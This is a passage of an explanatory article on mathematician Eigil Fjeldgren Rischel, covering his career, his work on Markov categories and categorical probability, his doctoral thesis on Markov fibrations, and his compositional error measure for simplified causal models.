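# Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel: Work in Category Theory and Public Record on AI Alignment

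## Career and mathematical background

Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel is a mathematician who works in category theory, which studies objects through the maps between them and how those maps chain together. Most of his papers apply it to probability. Others deal with causal models, games, and systems that change over time. He trained in Copenhagen and received his doctorate from the University of Strathclyde, in Glasgow, in February 2026. As of March 2026, he was at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia.

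### From Copenhagen to Tallinn

Rischel studied mathematics at the University of Copenhagen. In his master's thesis there, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, he arranged models of cause and effect into a category. The university's undated notice of the defence lists Sebastian Weichwald as supervisor and Rasmus Ejlers Møgelberg, of the IT University of Copenhagen, as examiner.

In *Infinite products and zero–one laws in categorical probability* (2020), Tobias Fritz and Rischel proved general versions of two classical theorems about infinite collections of random variables. Fritz was at the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, and the July 2020 version of the paper gives Rischel's affiliation as Copenhagen's Department of Mathematical Sciences. That same year, Rischel gave a talk, "Introduction to Markov categories", at the Categorical Probability and Statistics Workshop.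 The talk is on YouTube, and his entry on nLab, an online wiki for category theory and related mathematics, links to it.

By 2021 Rischel had moved from a mathematics department to Strathclyde's Department of Computer and Information Sciences. That year he and Weichwald, who was still in Copenhagen, published *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The paper returned to the subject of Rischel's master's thesis.

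Rischel received his doctorate five years later. His thesis, *Markov Fibrations* (2026), developed a theory of two-stage random processes and applied it to games and dynamical systems. The title page is dated 2025, but he signed the declaration on 17 February 2026, and the university's record gives 25 February as the award date. The university lists one supervisor, Bob Atkey, but in the acknowledgements Rischel thanks three other people, Neil Ghani, Radu Mardare and Jules Hedges, for serving as his advisors during what he calls a "somewhat tumultuous process". His supervisors may have changed during the doctorate, but neither document explains the difference.

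The acknowledgements also say that he did "a good chunk" of the thesis work while employed at the Compositional Systems Laboratory of Tallinn University of Technology. *Convex Duality made Difficult* (Rischel, 2026), a paper from March 2026, lists Tallinn as his affiliation, the latest on record. He therefore probably kept the post after his doctorate, though none of these documents give its title or starting date. A footnote in the paper credits the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with supporting the work. The paper is about the mathematics of optimization and mentions AI only in that footnote.

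Rischel also released a single-author paper on the foundations of probability in December 2025. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (March 2026), which he wrote with Lynch, Myers and Sam Staton, gives a uniform way to describe the possible histories of a random system.

### Categories and morphisms

All of this work starts from the definition of a *category*. Rischel and Weichwald give the definition in four parts: a collection of objects, arrows called *morphisms* that each run from one object to another, a rule for composing (chaining) morphisms, and an identity morphism on each object.

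The standard example of a category has sets as its objects and functions as its morphisms. If $f$ is a function from a set $X$ to a set $Y$, and $g$ is a function from $Y$ to a set $Z$, then applying $f$ first and $g$ second gives a function from $X$ to $Z$, written $g \circ f$ and read from right to left. For example, if $f$ adds one to a whole number, $g$ doubles it and $h$ squares it, then applying $f$, $g$ and $h$ in order takes 3 to 4, then 8, then 64.

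Two laws have to hold. Composition must be associative, meaning that

$$h \circ (g \circ f) = (h \circ g) \circ f.$$

In the example, one can treat "add one, then double" as a single step and then square, or add one and then treat "double, then square" as a single step. Both give 64. Associativity concerns the grouping of the steps, not their order. Doubling 3 and then adding one gives 7, whereas adding one first and then doubling gives 8. The other law is that composing $f$ with an identity morphism, on either side, gives back $f$. For sets, the identity is the function that returns its input.

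In a category, morphisms need not be functions, and objects need not contain anything. Rischel and Weichwald give a toy example with two objects, a star and a club. Its only morphisms are the two identities and one arrow from the star to the club. That arrow doesn't compute anything, but it meets the only requirement, which is to compose properly with the identities.

In a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, Rischel suggested that category theory is about "paths in graphs up to equivalence", and especially about how paths relate to other paths. A graph consists of dots joined by arrows, and a category also records which paths along the arrows are equivalent. For example, doubling a number and then adding two is one path, and adding one and then doubling is another. They pass through different intermediate numbers, but they are equal as functions, since $2(n+1) = 2n+2$, so they are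 the same morphism in the category. A large part of category theory consists of equations of this kind between composites.

### Markov kernels

A function returns one definite output for each input. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that gives, for each input, a probability distribution over outputs. With finitely many inputs and outputs, one can write the whole kernel down as a table. Here is one for the weather in an invented town:

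| Today | Sunny tomorrow | Rainy tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rainy | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row is a distribution, so each row adds up to 1. The columns need not.

Now suppose that today is sunny and someone asks about the day after tomorrow. There are two ways for that day to be sunny. Tomorrow may be sunny and the next day sunny as well, with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Or tomorrow may be rainy and the next day sunny, with probability $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$. The total is 0.72. The same calculation for the other three entries gives the two-day table:

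| Today | Sunny in two days | Rainy in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Rainy | 0.56 | 0.44 |

This assumes that the weather on one day is all that matters for the next, so that a rainy Tuesday after a sunny Monday is no different from any other rainy Tuesday. The procedure is ordinary matrix multiplication. If $f_{xy}$ is the probability that the first kernel takes $x$ to $y$, and $g_{yz}$ the probability that the second takes $y$ to $z$, then

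$$(g \circ f)_{xz} = \sum_y f_{xy}\, g_{yz}.$$

Probabilists know it as the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation.

The second kernel can differ from the first, and its outputs can be of a different kind from its inputs. Suppose a resident carries an umbrella with probability 0.1 on sunny days and 0.7 on rainy ones. These probabilities define a kernel from weather to umbrellas. Chaining it after the one-day weather table gives the chance of an umbrella tomorrow as $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.22$ if today is sunny and $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.46$ if today is rainy.

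Matrix multiplication is associative, and multiplying by a table with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere changes nothing. Finite sets therefore form a category, called FinStoch, with these probability tables as its morphisms. It differs from the category of sets and functions, although the two share many objects. A probability distribution is also a morphism in FinStoch. Its input is a set with a single element, so its table has one row. For example, a forecast that gives today even odds of sun and rain is the row (0.5, 0.5). Composing it with the weather table gives (0.6, 0.4) for tomorrow, and composing once more gives (0.64, 0.36) for the day after. Multiplying the forecast by the two-day table gives the same answer in one step, because multiplication is associative.

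Tables run out when the outputs form a continuum, such as temperatures. There a kernel $f$ assigns to each input $x$ a probability for each suitable set of outputs, and the sum turns into an integral. Fritz and Rischel write the probability that the composite lands in a set $T$ as

$$(gf)(T \mid x) = \int g(T \mid y)\, f(dy \mid x).$$

As in the weather table, we weight every possible intermediate result by its probability and add them up.

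### Copying, discarding and randomness

Probability theory needs more structure than chaining alone, which gives no way to describe two random quantities at once. A *Markov category* is a category whose morphisms behave like Markov kernels, with operations for running processes side by side and for copying and discarding values. In *The Universal Property of Measure-Theoretic Probability*, Rischel (2025) credits the name to Fritz and traces the idea to earlier work by Golubtsov.

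Running two processes side by side, written $f \otimes g$, means that each gets its own input and their random outputs are independent. If the weather in two towns follows the weather table independently, and today is sunny in one and rainy in the other, the chance that both are sunny tomorrow is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. Copying takes a value $x$ to the pair $(x, x)$ with probability 1. Discarding takes every value to the only element of a one-element set, so the original value is lost.

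These operations behave as their names suggest. Copying a value and then discarding one of the copies is the same as doing nothing. Swapping the two copies makes no difference, and neither does the order in which one makes further copies. For every morphism in the category, running the process and discarding the result is the same as discarding the input without running the process. For tables, this means that each row adds up to 1. Some weather is certain to occur tomorrow whatever today's weather is, so the probabilities total 1 in both rows, $0.8 + 0.2$ and $0.4 + 0.6$.

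Running a random process and then copying the result is not generally the same as copying the input and running the process on each copy. For example, copying the result of one coin flip always gives two matching results, but two separate flips can differ.

Flip one fair coin and write the result down twice. The outcome is heads-heads with probability 1/2 or tails-tails with probability 1/2, and the two entries never disagree. Now flip two fair coins. All four combinations have probability 1/4, so the entries disagree half the time. (A coin flip has no real input, so copying the input here means nothing more than starting the process twice.)

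| Outcome | One flip, copied | Two flips |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Heads, tails | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1/4 |
| Tails, tails | 1/2 | 1/4 |

For a process with no randomness in it the two procedures do agree. Doubling 3 and copying the answer gives (6, 6), and so does copying the 3 and doubling each copy. This turns into a definition. A morphism $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ is *deterministic* if

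$$\mathrm{copy}_Y \circ f = (f \otimes f) \circ \mathrm{copy}_X.$$

The equation uses only composition, side-by-side running and copying, so it makes sense in any Markov category. In FinStoch, the morphisms that satisfy it are exactly the ordinary functions. Fix an input $x$ and an output $y$, and let $p$ be the probability of getting $y$ from $x$. Running the morphism once and copying the output gives the pair $(y, y)$ with probability $p$, while running it twice gives that pair with probability $p^2$. The equation therefore requires $p = p^2$, so $p$ is 0 or 1. Since each row adds up to 1, exactly one output in each row has probability 1, and the table describes an ordinary function. The weather table fails the test because, from a sunny day, one run copied gives sun-sun with probability 0.8, while two runs give it with probability 0.64.

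The coins also show how a Markov category represents dependence. In both the copied flip and the double flip, each entry is heads half the time, so the two have the same marginals (the distributions of each entry taken alone). An ordinary function into a set of pairs is determined by its two components, but a kernel also depends on how the components vary together. As Rischel describes it in his thesis, copying the input and running two processes side by side always produces the independent joint distribution, and other joint distributions with the same marginals express dependence.

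The morphisms of a Markov category don't have to be probability tables. Sets and functions also form a Markov category, in which every morphism is deterministic. Fritz and Rischel give another example from algebra. Its objects are commutative rings, which are systems where one can add, subtract and multiply as with whole numbers. Its morphisms are maps that respect addition and the number 1, with the direction of every arrow reversed, and multiplication serves as copying. The "deterministic" morphisms are the maps that also respect multiplication. This example involves no chance, but any theorem that follows from the Markov category rules alone holds in it.

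### AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers usually cannot write that intention down in full, so they train a system on something they can measure, such as a score or people's ratings of its answers. The system may then do well by that measure in ways that nobody wanted.

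## Probability built from category theory

In his first two papers on probability, Rischel and his co-authors proved classical theorems from the Markov category rules and a few added assumptions. He later asked which rules single out ordinary probability. Fritz and Rischel compare the Markov category approach to Euclid's geometry, which describes points and lines only through their relations to one another rather than building them out of numbers, as Descartes's does.

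### Infinitely many random variables

The Markov category rules let any finite number of processes run side by side. An endless run of coin flips needs infinitely many, so Fritz and Rischel first had to define an infinite product. They started from Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a classical result. Suppose every finite set of flips has a joint distribution, and these distributions are consistent. For example, discarding flip 3 from the distribution for flips 1, 2 and 3 gives the one for flips 1 and 2. Then, by the theorem, exactly one distribution on infinite sequences has all of them as its marginals.

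Fritz and Rischel turned this theorem into a definition. For a family of objects $X_i$ indexed by a set $J$, let $X_F$ be the ordinary product of the objects indexed by a finite subset $F$ of $J$. An *infinite tensor product* is an object $X_J$ with a map $\pi_F : X_J \to X_F$ for every $F$, such that every consistent family of morphisms $A \to X_F$ comes from exactly one morphism $A \to X_J$. The same must hold after placing any further object $Y$ beside $X_J$ and each $X_F$, which ensures that placing one more object beside $X_J$ gives the infinite tensor product of the larger family.

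A *Kolmogorov product* is an infinite tensor product in which every $\pi_F$ is deterministic. For instance, reading off the first ten flips of a sequence should add no randomness.

Only some Markov categories have such products. The main example is BorelStoch, which has Kolmogorov products of countably many objects. Its morphisms are Markov kernels, and its objects are the *standard Borel spaces*, which up to relabelling are the finite and countable sets and the real line. FinStoch has no infinite products except trivial ones, because its objects are finite sets and an endless run of coin flips has infinitely many possible results.

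Infinite products can also fail to exist in a category that tracks possibility instead of probability, where a morphism assigns to each input a nonempty set of possible outputs. For example, the set of all binary sequences and the set of those with at least one 1 look the same on every finite stretch, because any finite string of 0s and 1s can begin a sequence that has a 1 somewhere. The finite marginals therefore don't determine the full set of sequences, and the infinite product doesn't exist.

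### The Kolmogorov zero–one law

In the law's classical form, an event determined by an infinite sequence of independent random variables has probability 0 or 1 if it is independent of every finite set of those variables.

The categorical version has a morphism $p : A \to X_J$, which generates the random sequence, and a deterministic morphism $s : X_J \to T$, which computes something from it. The object $A$ allows for an input, such as the bias of a coin. Fritz and Rischel assume that the variables are independent of one another given $A$, and that for every finite $F$ the output of $s$ is independent of the variables in $F$ given $A$. They conclude that the composite $s \circ p$ is deterministic.

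The proof is short. If $x$ is the random sequence and $t = s(x)$ is the computed value, we can add $t$ to the collection as one more variable. The variables in any finite batch from this larger collection are independent. This follows from the first assumption if the batch leaves out $t$, and from both assumptions together if it includes $t$.

The next step is to show that $t$ is independent of the entire sequence $x$. Taking the pair $(x, t)$ from a single run and taking $x$ and $t$ from two separate runs are both morphisms into the product of $X_J$ and $T$. That product is also an infinite product, by the requirement about placing a further object beside $X_J$, so the finite marginals determine any morphism into it. By the previous step, the two morphisms have the same finite marginals, so they are equal.

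Let $x'$ be the sequence from the second run. Then $(x, s(x))$ has the same distribution as $(x, s(x'))$. Applying $s$ to the first entry of each pair shows that $(s(x), s(x))$ has the same distribution as $(s(x), s(x'))$. So $s \circ p$ satisfies the equation that defines a deterministic morphism:

$$\mathrm{copy}_T \circ (s \circ p) = \big((s \circ p) \otimes (s \circ p)\big) \circ \mathrm{copy}_A.$$

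The left side uses the assumption that $s$ is deterministic, since running $s$ on two copies of $x$ must give the same result as running it once and copying the answer. For an event, the conclusion means that its probability is 0 or 1.

One example is the event that the share of heads in infinitely many fair coin flips tends to one half. Here $s$ is an ordinary function from sequences of flips to yes or no, so it is deterministic. The first $n$ flips contribute at most $n$ heads, so after $N$ flips they account for at most $n/N$ of the share, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. So whether the event happens depends only on the later flips, which are independent of the first $n$. The law therefore applies, and the probability is 0 or 1.

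The law doesn't determine whether the probability is 0 or 1, because the same argument applies word for word to the event that the share of heads tends to one third. The strong law of large numbers is needed to show that the first event has probability 1 and the second probability 0. According to Rischel's December 2025 paper, Fritz and others have since proved a version of the strong law for Markov categories too.

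### The Hewitt–Savage law and topology

Some events, such as the numbers of heads and tails being equal infinitely often, need a different argument. Changing the first flip from heads to tails shifts every later difference between the two counts by two, so it isn't obvious that the event is independent of the first flip. But reordering finitely many flips leaves the counts unchanged from the last moved flip onwards, so it can't affect whether the event occurs.

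The Hewitt–Savage law covers such cases. If the variables are independent and identically distributed, and reordering finitely many of them never changes the event, then the event has probability 0 or 1. Fritz and Rischel's proof splits the sequence into two infinite parts, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered flips. They show that the answer computed from either part alone agrees with the full answer with probability 1. The two parts are independent, so the answer is independent of itself, which again makes it deterministic.

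The categorical version needs the Markov category to be *causal*. Roughly, this means that if choosing between two processes doesn't affect what happens after a given stage, it also doesn't affect how those later results relate to earlier ones. BorelStoch is causal, but the category of commutative rings from the previous section is not.

Fritz and Rischel also apply the Kolmogorov law outside measure theory, to a category of topological spaces in which a morphism assigns to each input a *closed* set of possible outputs. The infinite products exist when the sets are closed, unlike in the example of sequences with at least one 1. The law then implies that a continuous function from an infinite product of spaces to a Hausdorff space (one where any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods) must be constant if it is independent of every finite set of its inputs.

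A simple case can be checked by hand. Suppose $f$ is a continuous function on binary sequences whose value doesn't change when finitely many digits do. Take sequences $x$ and $y$, and replace the first $n$ digits of $x$ with those of $y$. The value of $f$ is still $f(x)$, but the altered sequence approaches $y$ as $n$ grows, so by continuity $f(x) = f(y)$.

The Hewitt–Savage law doesn't carry over to this category, which isn't causal. In probability, the classical Kolmogorov law holds for all measurable spaces, but Fritz and Rischel recover it only for standard Borel spaces, and they call their version "strictly less general" in that respect. They left open whether some Markov category gives the full classical law. They also asked for an interesting causal Markov category with Kolmogorov products of every size.

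### Distributions as objects

In FinStoch, a weather forecast is a morphism, but the collection of all possible forecasts is not an object. The objects of FinStoch are finite sets, and there are infinitely many ways to divide probability between sun and rain. Rischel next worked with Fritz, Tomáš Gonda and Paolo Perrone on Markov categories in which such collections are objects.

*Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2020) calls a Markov category *representable* if every object $X$ has a *distribution object* $PX$ and a *sampling map* $PX \to X$, which draws a value from a distribution. Every morphism $A \to X$ must arise by sampling from exactly one deterministic morphism $A \to PX$. The weather table, for example, becomes an ordinary function that takes "sunny" to the distribution (0.8, 0.2) and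 "rainy" to (0.4, 0.6). BorelStoch is representable.

They prove that one can rebuild a representable Markov category from its deterministic morphisms and $P$, using two operations. The first turns a value into the distribution that is certain of it. The second averages a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. For example, if a fair coin decides between a forecast of 80 percent sun and one of 40 percent, the average is 60 percent. A construction with operations like these that satisfy suitable laws is called a *monad*. A monad gives back the original deterministic morphisms only if the distributions that are certain of one value are the only ones independent of themselves.

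### Comparing experiments

Distribution objects also make it possible to state theorems about beliefs. Fritz and colleagues treat a statistical experiment as a morphism $f : \Theta \to X$ from hypotheses to results. The experiment $f$ is more informative than another experiment $g : \Theta \to Y$ if some morphism $c : X \to Y$, called a *garbling map*, satisfies $c \circ f = g$. Anyone who has the result of $f$ can then imitate $g$ by adding noise, without knowing which hypothesis is true.

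Their example is a company that tests metal rods in one of two ways. Either test may damage the rod, so the company can run only one on each.

| Rod | Passes oscillation test | Passes threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Faulty | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Suppose a clerk takes the oscillation results and changes each pass to a fail with probability 0.25, leaving the fails alone. A safe rod then passes with probability $0.96 \times 0.75 = 0.72$ and a faulty one with probability $0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.45$. The threshold test has these same probabilities, so it is a noisier version of the oscillation test, and the company has no reason to use it if the two cost the same.

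The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem describes the same comparison in terms of what a tester believes afterwards. Suppose half of all rods are safe.

| Result | Probability of result | Chance that the rod is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation, pass | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Oscillation, fail | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Threshold, pass | 0.585 | 0.62 |
| Threshold, fail | 0.415 | 0.34 |

The beliefs average to one half for both tests, but those from the oscillation test are more spread out. The clerk's noise causes the difference. Of the fails in the clerk's records, 47 percent are altered passes, which have a 0.62 chance of being safe, and 53 percent are real fails, which have a 0.09 chance. The weighted average is 0.34. By the theorem, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when its beliefs can be obtained by replacing each of the other's beliefs with a random belief whose average equals the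 original.

The classical theorem assumes finitely many hypotheses. Fritz and colleagues prove it in any Markov category that allows Bayesian updating and has suitably well-behaved distribution objects. With a fixed prior (the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before the test), the set of hypotheses can be any size, though the garbling map then only has to work with probability 1 under that prior. They note that this was already known for BorelStoch. One proof now covers many settings, although they had barely begun to apply it to new ones.

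They also found that with uncountably many hypotheses, there can be a garbling map for each prior but none that works for all priors. In their counterexample, adapted from Blackwell and Ramamoorthi, an observer sees one infinite sequence of the letters $a$ and $b$ and has to tell whether the probability that the $n$th letter is $a$ tends to 1 or to 0. An observer with a prior can choose in advance a set of positions where the letters are almost certainly all the same from some point on, but no single rule works without a prior.

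### A fair coin and the universal property of BorelStoch

These theorems hold in many Markov categories. In *The Universal Property of Measure-Theoretic Probability*, Rischel asked what distinguishes BorelStoch from the others. The rules of a Markov category aren't enough to distinguish it, since sets and functions satisfy all of them without any randomness. Randomness has to be added, and Rischel chose a fair coin as its source.

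A *coinflip* is a morphism $f : I \to I + I$, where $I$ is the one-element object and the two copies of $I$ in the disjoint union $I + I$ represent the faces of the coin. It must satisfy two equations. The first says that swapping the faces leaves $f$ unchanged, and the second says that swapping "heads then tails" with "tails then heads" leaves two successive flips unchanged. In FinStoch, the first equation forces heads and tails to have equal probability, 1/2 each, and the second then holds automatically. The equations still make sense in a category whose morphisms have no numerical probabilities.

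Under mild assumptions, a category has at most one coinflip. If there were two, one could flip both coins and record whether they match. Whatever the second coin shows, the first is fair, so the record behaves like a flip of the first coin. By the same reasoning, it behaves like a flip of the second, so the two coinflips are equal.

The main theorem uses the notion of an *initial* object, which has exactly one morphism to every object of its category. The whole numbers are initial among rings. Any ring has a 1, so it has a $1 + 1$ and a $1 + 1 + 1$, and there is only one way to map the whole numbers into it while respecting addition and multiplication. Rischel's theorem puts BorelStoch in the same position: it is initial among countably extensive, Boolean Markov categories with a coinflip and countable Kolmogorov products. (The maps between these categories must preserve the structure, and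 uniqueness is up to the usual notion of sameness.)

"Countably extensive" means that countably many objects have a disjoint union, and that a deterministic morphism into such a union divides its source into matching pieces. "Boolean" means that every part of an object has a complement, so whether a value lies in that part always has a deterministic yes-or-no answer. Rischel calls this condition less common. It tends to fail where morphisms must be continuous, because the answer jumps at the edge of the part. Countable Kolmogorov products provide infinite sequences of random variables, and the coinflip provides the randomness.

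Ruiyuan Chen had already characterised the category of standard Borel spaces and measurable functions, the deterministic part of BorelStoch, as initial among extensive, Boolean categories with countable limits, which include countably infinite products. Rischel's theorem extends this result to Markov kernels. Any Markov kernel between standard Borel spaces is a measurable function of its input and an infinite sequence of fair coin flips. Chen's theorem determines where the function must be sent, and the uniqueness of the coinflip does the same for the flips.

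Different functions can represent the same kernel, which makes the proof hard. For example, to say "yes" with probability one third, one can flip a fair coin until the first heads and say "yes" if it came on an even-numbered flip, since $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots = \tfrac13$. One can also read the flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and say "yes" if it is below one third. Rischel had to prove that functions that represent the same kernel have the same image in every category that meets the hypotheses.

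The first recipe also assumes that heads eventually comes up. In ordinary probability this follows because the chance of $n$ tails in a row is $1/2^n$. An abstract category may have no such numbers, so Rischel used the Kolmogorov zero–one law. The event "only finitely many heads" is independent of every finite set of flips, so whether it happens is deterministic. By symmetry, "only finitely many tails" has the same outcome, and since both can't happen at once, neither does.

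A companion theorem characterises FinStoch similarly, assuming also that infinite averages, such as half of one morphism plus a quarter of the next and so on, exist and are unique. In 2009 Fritz described FinStoch by generators and equations, with the real numbers built into the generators. In Rischel's version, real-valued probabilities arise from repeated fair choices.

Rischel hopes such axioms can serve as building blocks for simple probabilistic programming languages, though general measurable functions are hard to represent on a computer. The theorem also does not cover larger spaces, such as the space of all real-valued functions of continuous time. Fritz and Antonio Lorenzin have described a bigger category, BaireStoch, which contains BorelStoch and has Kolmogorov products of every size. Rischel conjectures a related universal property for it.

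### Markov fibrations

Rischel's doctoral thesis addresses a different problem with randomness. Suppose each kind of weather has its own list of activities: swimming and hiking for sun, museums for rain. A calendar that assigns one kind of weather to each date then also gives each date a list of activities. A *Grothendieck fibration* is a structure that supports this kind of reindexing along functions. A forecast of 80 percent sun doesn't determine a list for tomorrow, but one can still choose both the weather and a suitable activity at random.

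A *Markov fibration* weakens Grothendieck's definition to allow for this. In the central example, an indexed family is a deterministic morphism $E \to X$, which takes each activity to its weather. A morphism between families is a pair of kernels, one between the families and one between their index objects. These must be compatible, meaning that drawing a new item and looking up its index gives the same distribution as looking up the old item's index and drawing a new index from it.

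The random step draws a new index $y$ and keeps the old index $x$, so it takes $x$ to the pair $(x, y)$. Both entries can be read off the pair deterministically, so one can reindex both families over the pairs in the ordinary way. This leaves a morphism between two families over the same index object. Reversing this morphism and leaving the random step unchanged gives the *fiberwise opposite*.

The reversal matters for processes that run forwards and then backwards. In a game, a player sees $x$, chooses $y$, and later receives a payoff that depends on the choice. A *lens* describes this with one function from $X$ to $Y$ and another that carries information back. Researchers had generalised lenses to *optics*, which allow random steps, and to *dependent lenses*, which let the kind of information that comes back vary with the choice. They had long sought "dependent optics" that would do both.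 Rischel obtains them for Markov categories as fiberwise opposites, which contain the usual optics as a special case. He notes that an earlier proposal by Vertechi fails to do this for Markov categories.

In the thesis he applies the theory to game theory, where it lets a player both randomise and choose between two branches with different moves and payoffs. He also extends David Jaz Myers's theory of dynamical systems, in which a system's next state could be random but its output was determined by its current state. Rischel's version allows the output to be random too. One intended use is modelling how machine-learning systems train, since they learn from random samples of data.

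The theory assumes that the Markov category is *positive*, meaning that a deterministic variable is independent of every other variable. Some theorems also need both conditional distributions and supports (the set of outcomes that can occur), and Rischel knew of both together only in categories of a discrete character, such as FinStoch. Type theorists have met a very similar problem with data that a program may not copy, and he writes that the precise relationship between some of their theories and Markov fibrations is not yet known.

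## Measuring the error of simplified causal models

People often replace a detailed causal model with a simpler one, and later simplify that one too. In their 2021 paper, Rischel and Weichwald ask how much the last model can differ from the first. They put causal models into a category and define the error of a simplification so that the error of two simplifications in a row is at most the sum of their separate errors.

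### Observing a variable and setting it

An *interventional causal model* gives one joint distribution over its variables for each way of acting on the system. Rischel and Weichwald build theirs from a finite graph with no loops, whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. Each variable has finitely many possible values and a *mechanism*, which is a Markov kernel from the values of the variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) to its own value.

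A hypothetical room has two heaters, which are on independently with probabilities 0.2 and 0.25. The chance that the room is warm at noon depends on how many heaters are on.

| Heaters on | Probability | Chance that the room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Overall, the room is warm with probability 0.25. Observing that it is warm raises the probability that a heater is on from 0.40 to 0.88. If someone instead warms the room by lighting a fire, the warmth is no evidence about the heaters, and the probability stays at 0.40. Causal modellers write this intervention as do(room = warm).

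One computes the effect of an intervention by fixing the variables it sets, ignoring their mechanisms, and then drawing each remaining variable from its mechanism once its parents have values. Because the graph has no loops, some variable is always ready to be drawn. Rischel and Weichwald prove that when two are ready at once, the order makes no difference.

### Exact transformations

In 2017 Paul Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues defined an *exact transformation* from a detailed causal model to a simpler one. It translates the detailed model's states and permitted interventions into states and interventions of the simpler model. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same distribution as translating the intervention and applying it in the simpler model.

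*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) retells a standard example in which a campaign can run two advertisements before 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for every voter, while the simpler one has only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 and whether the petition passes. The simplification introduces no error here, because the result depends only on the total number of yes votes. Setting a group's count to 20 has the same effect on the result whichever 20 members vote yes.

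Rubenstein and colleagues showed that if a model M transforms exactly into M′, and M′ into M″, then M transforms exactly into M″. But few simplifications are exact. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of total cholesterol, which combines low-density and high-density cholesterol. Two diets can produce the same total with different mixtures of the two kinds, and these mixtures affect health differently, so "set total cholesterol to this level" is ambiguous.

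Rubenstein and colleagues address this by forbidding the troublesome interventions, but their approach can't express that some ways of carrying out an intervention are more likely than others. Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern instead assigned probabilities to these different ways, and Rischel and Weichwald adopt this idea.

They do not adopt the same authors' measure of error, which depends on a distance between outcomes that the modeller chooses. They object that choosing this distance requires the modeller to decide how much the high-level variables matter just after inventing them, and to know what the model is for. Anyone who knows that, they argue, could check whether the model recommends good actions instead. Without a distance between outcomes, however, a forecast of 20 degrees is as wrong when the truth is 21 as when it is 40. *Distributionally Robust Causal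 Abstractions* (2025) goes back to assuming a metric on the high-level distributions.

### Small errors that don't add up

The paper is mainly about another difficulty with approximate transformations. Rischel and Weichwald describe two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, that affect a temperature on a scale from 1 to 100. The first simplification, from M to M′, deletes the influence of one machine, and the second, from M′ to M″, deletes the influence of the other.

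They first measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. With both machines set to 100, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between M and M″. M gives a 39 percent chance of a temperature above 1, and M″ gives about 1 percent. (The paper prints 0.01 percent, but its formulas give about 1 percent.) They show in an appendix that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence for each step is arbitrarily small.

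Modellers seldom know the true model, so they check a new model against the last accepted one. If small errors can combine into a huge one, passing that check is little evidence that the new model is close to the original. Rischel and Weichwald therefore require compositionality, meaning that two successive transformations must compose into one whose error is at most the sum of their errors.

### A category with errors

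The objects of their category, FinMod, are finite interventional causal models. A morphism $f : M \to M'$ has three parts:

- a map that assigns every variable of $M$ to a variable of $M'$, leaving none of the latter empty;
- a measurement function $f^m$, which computes the value of each variable of $M'$ from the variables assigned to it;
- an intervention kernel $f^i$, which takes each intervention on $M'$ to a distribution over ways of carrying it out in $M$.

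So measurements travel up to the simpler model and interventions travel down to the detailed one. None of this requires the two models to agree, and the error measures how badly they disagree. For a set $S$ of variables in $M'$, let $I'_S$ be the kernel that takes chosen values of those variables to the resulting joint distribution in $M'$, and let $I_S$ be the kernel for the corresponding variables in $M$. Then

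$$\mathrm{error}(f) = \max_S \, d\big(I'_S,\; f^m \circ I_S \circ f^i\big).$$

The first kernel is the simpler model's prediction. The second carries the intervention down, runs the detailed model and translates the result back up.

The distance $d$ comes from the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to draw a value from distribution $p$ or from distribution $q$. The divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the value reveals about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they never overlap. In terms of entropy $H$, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits,

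$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q).$$

The distance is the square root of this, and the distance between two kernels is the largest distance for any input.

### Deriving the bound

Let $f : M \to M'$ and $g : M' \to M''$ be two transformations, and fix a set of variables in $M''$ to intervene on. Write $I$, $I'$ and $I''$ for the corresponding kernels in the three models. The composite transformation carries an intervention down through $g^i$ and then $f^i$, runs $M$, and translates the result up through $f^m$ and then $g^m$. The quantity to bound is therefore the distance between $I''$ and $g^m f^m I f^i g^i$.

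The prediction of the middle model, $g^m I' g^i$, serves as a stopover. By the triangle inequality, going directly is no longer than going by way of the stopover:

$$d(I'',\, g^m f^m I f^i g^i) \le d(I'',\, g^m I' g^i) + d(g^m I' g^i,\; g^m f^m I f^i g^i).$$

The first term on the right is at most $\mathrm{error}(g)$, by definition. The second compares $I'$ with $f^m I f^i$, but with $g^i$ applied before both and $g^m$ after both. The extra processing can't push them further apart:

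- Applying $g^m$ afterwards only processes the value that was drawn, and processing a value can't make it reveal more about the coin.
- Applying $g^i$ beforehand picks the input at random. Even an observer who knew which input came up would learn no more about the coin than in the case of the most revealing input, and $d$ already uses that worst case.

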